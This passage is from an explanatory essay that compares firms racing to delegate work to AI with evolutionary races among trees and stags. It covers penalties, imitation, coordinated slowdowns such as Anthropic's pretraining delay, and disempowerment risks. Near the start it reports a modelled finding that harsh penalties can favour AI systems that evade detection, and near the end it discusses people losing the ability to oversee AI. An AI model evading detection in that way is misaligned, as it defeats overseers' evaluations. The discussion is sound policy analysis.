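Someone has to provide the resources for better tests, a problem that *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) includes in its model. Helping people takes resources that an AI lineage could have used to reproduce. Help that benefits everyone also benefits rival lineages, including those that contribute nothing. Selection can still favour helpful AI if people reward it specifically, for example by restoring the most helpful systems first after a breakdown. This works only while AI needs people to help it recover and people can tell which systems have helped them.

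But the people who make these checks bear the full burden, while others share the benefits. In the model, selection among people can therefore eliminate checking, and helpful AI then loses its advantage. Firms could face a similar problem, since a firm that carefully tests a widely used AI system pays for the tests, while its competitors also benefit from any improvement. Heavier penalties for bad behaviour do not necessarily help. In Lo and Zhao's model, very strong penalties can favour systems that evade detection over systems that comply if evaluation is imperfect.

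## Where the comparison with firms fails

The science writer Michael Shermer (2012), in *Another Fatal Conceit*, a critical review of Frank's *The Darwin Economy*, quotes the biologist Jared Diamond's warning that "analogy is dangerous guidance". Diamond told him that people should judge government regulation without reference to what the peacock's tail does for peacocks. Vromen (2012), in a friendlier review, *Challenging the Libertarian Mind*, raises the related objection that economists knew long before Frank's book, and without Darwin, that people who pursue their own interests can leave everyone worse off.

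Both objections are fair, since evidence about forests proves nothing about banks. But many differences between trees and firms don't affect the warning about delegation. A difference matters only if it changes how much the race costs, who bears the cost, or whether anyone can stop it. The warning is weaker for firms in two ways, since AI can produce things that people want, and people can foresee a race and make rules. It is stronger in three others, since firms can pass their costs on, AI can become cheaper, and a firm may lose the ability to reverse its delegation. Firms also imitate each other, which speeds up both good and bad changes.

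### What the race leaves behind

The most important difference in favour of delegation to AI is that it can create something new, whereas a trunk only lifts a tree's leaves into light that was already falling on the forest. Customers may get cheaper contracts, faster repairs or better drugs, and if they gain enough, they may be glad that firms raced.

Growing wood reduces the number of seeds a forest's trees can produce, but beetles, fungi and woodpeckers live in the wood, and people build houses from it. Similarly, firms that spend all their gains from AI on keeping up with one another may make their customers much better off, even if their shareholders end up no richer. Anyone who calls a delegation race wasteful should therefore specify who loses.

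Contests for status can have useful by-products too. A reader commenting on an essay by Frank cited the Mercedes S-Class in the 1980s. Some buyers stretched their budgets to impress their neighbours with one, but its safety features later spread to cheaper cars.

By-products do not show that a race was worthwhile, however, because the same resources might have produced more without it. Shermer uses this reasoning against government projects, citing the French economist Frédéric Bastiat, who argued that people see the bridge a government builds but not what taxpayers would have done with the money. The argument applies equally to firms, whose customers may see a better chatbot but not the products that its developers and users would otherwise have worked on.

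Shermer also argues that peacocks and elk are doing well as species, and that a showy trait is good for a species if the extra matings outweigh the losses to predators. But most of the matings one bull wins are lost by another, so they add little to the number of calves. A species can also do well despite a wasteful race, just as forests do well despite the race among trees for height.

So the value of what AI produces weakens the warning but does not remove it. If being ahead is worth more to firms than the work itself (s greater than b in the formula for firms), they can end up worse off than before even when their industry produces a great deal for its customers.

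### How practices spread between firms

Customers benefit from a cheaper method mainly because rivals copy it. Trees cannot copy one another, so a taller type spreads through a forest only as its offspring replace other trees. A firm, however, can adopt a rival's practice within months, buy the rival, or later drop the practice.

*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) compares a firm's routines, its established ways of working, to genes. The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter made that comparison well known in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). Harré also notes two ways in which routines differ from genes. Knowledge passes between organisations as well as from one generation to the next, and routines operate under rules that people deliberately design, so a company's board can forbid a routine.

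Company survival figures suggest that when an industry changes quickly, imitation matters more than the loss of firms. Shermer, who thinks companies resemble species because most eventually disappear, reports that only 74 of the 500 companies on Standard & Poor's original 1957 list survived through 1997. That is a loss of slightly less than 5 percent a year, or about 13 percent over three years, and many of the missing companies had probably merged with others rather than closed. If an industry went from delegating little to delegating a lot in three years, the loss of cautious firms could explain only a small part of the change, and most of it would have to come from managers changing their minds.

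This makes the forest a poor guide to how fast firms will delegate to AI. It also means that a delegation race requires only that managers of cautious firms fear bankruptcy, even if none of those firms go bankrupt.

Managers may also copy a practice before anyone knows its full effects. Block's share price jumped as soon as the company announced its layoffs, while any loss of expertise would take much longer to appear. Natural selection is slower, but it acts on a trait's actual effects on survival and reproduction, including those nobody has noticed.

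Imitation can also make it harder for competition between groups to favour restraint. Harré uses the Price equation, a standard tool of evolutionary theory, to divide the change in average performance into one part due to selection between groups and another due to selection within them. The first part depends on how much the groups differ. Muir's method worked on hens because some cages did much better than others. If firms in every country copy the same practices, the countries become more alike, and the more restrained ones have less chance to prove more successful.

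But firms can copy restraint as well. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, describes one way this happens in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei is describing his own company's strategy, so this is weak evidence of how well it works. The mechanism is plausible, though, because developers compete for skilled staff as well as customers. It would have less effect on a firm whose recruits don't care how it uses AI.

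### Rules that competitors want

Unlike trees, which cannot foresee how tall they will grow, managers can read about the race they are in, so one might expect them to avoid it.

Cycling shows why understanding a race may not be enough to stop it. When Shermer began racing in 1980, no serious cyclist trained in a helmet. Riders thought helmets slowed them down and made them look like amateurs. Shermer helped the manufacturer Bell design one that resembled the leather straps racers already wore, but professionals still avoided it. They began wearing helmets only when the sport's governing body required them in every race. Shermer was relieved, because he had wanted to wear one but hadn't wanted to stand out or give up a slight advantage. Frank uses ice hockey's helmet rules to make the same point. Shermer's account is especially useful because it appears in a review that argues against more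 regulation.

The riders already understood the problem, but they needed a rule that applied to all of them at once. As Vromen explains, cutting back alone only guarantees that a competitor won't win.

Cycling's governing body could enforce its helmet rule because riders had nowhere else to compete at that level. The rule was also easy to check, since anyone can see a helmet. But firms that delegate to AI can move work abroad, and an inspector may find it hard to tell whether a manager made a decision or merely approved the AI's.

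A tax can discourage a contest without anyone having to decide how much of it to allow. To curb competition over houses and parties, Frank proposes replacing income tax with a progressive tax on consumption. People would report their income and savings, and pay tax on the difference after a standard deduction of perhaps £20,000 for a family of four. A family that earned £100,000 and saved £20,000 would pay tax on £60,000. Rates would rise with spending, so the biggest spenders would have the most reason to cut back, and people who compare themselves with those spenders would feel less pressure to keep up. The automation tax in "The AI Layoff Trap" applies similar reasoning to jobs.

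Such rules have their own drawbacks. Shermer points out that each new agency needs offices and staff, is hard to close, and may be inefficient or corrupt. Another reader of Frank's essay predicted that wealthy people would move to countries without the tax. Vromen notes that Frank treats the prevalence of regulation as a sign that it serves some purpose. It may well, but the purpose could be to protect established firms from new ones.

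### When rivals might slow down by themselves

Two rivals might also show restraint without a regulator if they feared the same disaster. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, work out when this would happen. In their model, two AI developers each choose how fast to improve their technology, from standing still (0) to racing (1). Safety research advances at a steady speed g, between 0 and 1. Whenever the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. If the firms pause, the risk remains until safety research catches up.

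A firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own technology improves and shrinks at a rate β as its rival's does. Since α is larger than β, both firms gain when they advance together. In the formula for firms, β corresponds to s and α − β corresponds to b, except that these rates change profit by a percentage instead of a fixed amount.

A firm that keeps pace with safety research gives up 1 − g of progress per unit of time. If both firms do this, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). If one does it while the other races, the slower firm gives up (1 − g)α, which is more. The result depends on how the risk of disaster compares with these two figures. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, they are 0.5 and 1:

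| Disaster rate while racing | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| **Below 0.5** | Both firms race |
| **Between 0.5 and 1** | Both race or both keep pace with safety research |
| **Above 1** | Both keep pace with safety research |

In the table, the firms start level with each other and with safety research, and the units do not correspond to real years or probabilities. If safety research starts too far behind, the leader may keep racing even when the risk is high, because the wait would be too long.

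When the risk is in the middle range, foresight alone does not determine whether firms race. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader is slightly ahead of its rival and the disaster rate is equivalent to 0.9. On a scale where the leader currently earns profit at a rate of 1, continuing to race is worth 0.345 to the leader. Slowing down until the rival catches up is worth 0.340 if the rival then keeps racing, but the same formulas give about 0.370 if the rival slows down too. Both firms understand the danger and would prefer to slow down together, but each may still race because it expects the other to.

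Secrecy makes restraint harder to maintain. A firm that hides its progress can build up a lead before its rival finds out and responds. In the middle range, a long enough delay in discovery can rule out restraint that would otherwise be stable. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

These firms develop AI, but most firms that delegate work to AI buy it from someone else. An insurer that lets AI handle its claims does little to change the chance of a disaster that would end its profits. It may also have hundreds of competitors instead of one, and may not know how much they delegate. So even if developers could restrain themselves as the model describes, the firms that use their products might not be able to.

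### Anthropic's six-week delay

Some people at AI companies have recently sought ways to coordinate restraint. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. They said each company faced intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Amodei added that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support.

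In StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei announces in November that Anthropic has delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. He says the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around it, and that no incident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

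Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that Anthropic's delay of one training run had a much smaller effect on AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the group's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic did not stop its research during the delay.

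Anthropic also said it would experiment with waiting 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. Lifland's group expects that keeping this up while AI was accelerating its own development would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the group estimates would delay that automation by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

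These estimates are uncertain, and they measure when capabilities arrive, not how safe they are. Six weeks of work on security could matter more than a postponement of two or three days suggests. The delay counts against the claim that no company can hold back at all, but it was too short to test whether a company could hold back for long.

Anthropic may also have had more room to slow down than its rivals. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argued in September that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf also questioned whether the industry should police itself. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader has to slow down because the risk depends on the most advanced technology, so a company in second place could stop completely without reducing the risk.

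### Costs that fall on other people

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the two developers restrain themselves only because a disaster would end their own profits. If the harm fell entirely on other people, the developers would face no risk, and both would race.

Trees and stags use their own resources to grow trunks and antlers, which limits how far they can compete. Some animals do pass part of the harm from competing on to others, as when competing male lizards harass females, but firms have many more ways to do this. A bank can leave customers to deal with its AI's mistakes, and a company that lays off staff can leave the state to support them.

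The formula for firms shows how passing costs on to the public affects a race. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that b is 0.05, s is 0.1 and c is 0.01. If each firm bears the full cost, it stops at level 15 and nets 0.625. If half of the cost falls on the public, each firm considers only its own half and continues to level 30. It then nets 0.25, while the public bears a cost of 2.25 per firm. Passing on costs makes the firms worse off here because they use the saving to compete harder. If b were 0.2, passing on half of the cost would lead each firm to level 60 and a net of 4 instead of 2.5. The public would bear a cost of 9 per firm, and the firms would have good reason to oppose bearing the full cost themselves.

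Governments and courts can partly correct this by making firms compensate people whom their AI harms. Firms then bear more of the consequences of their own choices, as a tree does. Insurers may then charge careless firms more. Liability works less well when nobody can trace the harm to a particular firm, as with a general fall in demand for workers.

Not every cost to workers is a loss to society. A tree can't make seeds from the wood in its trunk, but when a firm stops paying a wage, the money goes to its owners or, through lower prices, to its customers. The worker is still worse off, perhaps for years, but counting all lost wages as waste from the race would overstate that waste.

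People probably agree more about such costs than about competition for rank. Frank argues that competitors harm one another indirectly by making success more expensive, and that the law should take this as seriously as direct harm. Vromen doubts that libertarians will accept this, because they think people have a right to compete as hard as they like. But few libertarians would claim a right to injure a bystander. It is therefore easier to justify regulating delegation that harms customers or the public than delegation that only puts pressure on rivals.

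### Limits that can move

Trees and antlers stop growing because the burden of wood and bone increases with size. Natural selection can adjust that burden, but it can't bring the burden of wood close to zero.

The price of using AI can fall much further, though AI still needs chips and electricity. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI systems can work without tiring, operate anywhere in the world and learn new tasks faster than people can. A task that is too expensive to delegate this year may not be next year. Evidence that forests settle at a stable height therefore gives no reason to expect that firms will settle at a stable level of delegation.

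Delegation has a different kind of limit from tree height or antler size, because a firm cannot delegate more than all of its work. Firms that reach that limit could still compete by buying better AI, just as stags of the same age and size can still differ in their antlers.

Firms delegate more as AI gets cheaper, but whether this harms them again depends on whether s exceeds b. A high price discourages careless delegation. As the price falls, the main remaining drawbacks of delegating are mistakes and lost expertise, which firms may not notice until later.

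Suppose that half of the cost in the earlier example is a gradual loss of expertise that managers overlook. They would again continue to level 30, but this time the firm would eventually bear the whole cost and net −2 instead of 0.25. Delayed effects still affect natural selection as long as they influence how many offspring an organism leaves, whereas a manager can omit a cost from the budget.

### Losing the ability to go back

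A firm that delegates its decisions to AI may find it hard to go back, because the people who knew how to do the work have left. A tree, by contrast, remains the same kind of competitor as it grows taller, and a stag starts again with new antlers every year.

A firm could get stuck with AI that leaves it worse off. Suppose it replaces a team with AI and later finds that the AI's mistakes leave it $80,000 a year worse off than before. Recruiting and training a new team would cost $400,000, which the firm would need five years to recover. If its managers plan only three years ahead, they will keep the AI, even though they would not have replaced the team had they known about the loss. A falling price for AI would make rebuilding the team even less attractive.

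The problem is worse if a whole industry delegates the same work. A law firm that stops training junior lawyers can hire from other firms, but if they all stop, after some years there may be few experienced lawyers to hire at any price. Kulveit and colleagues predict that investment in skills will fall, which could cause a shortage even before AI takes over the work.

Authority may be as hard to recover as skill. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could closely supervise AI, given the speed, scale and complexity of its work. A manager might keep the formal right to overrule an AI system but not know when to do so.

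Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose economic influence without any obvious failure. In what they call relative disempowerment, people stay rich or become richer while their share of economic influence shrinks. Because growth continues, the loss is hard to detect in the usual statistics. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the cruellest past societies depended on people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet people's basic needs. An economy that no longer needed human labour could fail to meet those needs without collapsing.

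Like the rest of their argument, this is a forecast, with no data on how quickly firms lose skills or authority. The studies of trees and antlers are of little help here, because they concern traits that leave the plant or animal able to keep competing. The closest biological parallel is perhaps a modern crop that depends on farmers to keep out weeds, although a crop, unlike a firm, never made decisions that it could hand over.

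Firms can protect themselves by keeping some people in practice, as airlines do when they have pilots fly by hand, and by regularly testing whether staff could take over if an AI system failed. But maintaining a rarely used skill is an absolute cost, and a firm under pressure from rivals may be tempted to cut that spending first.
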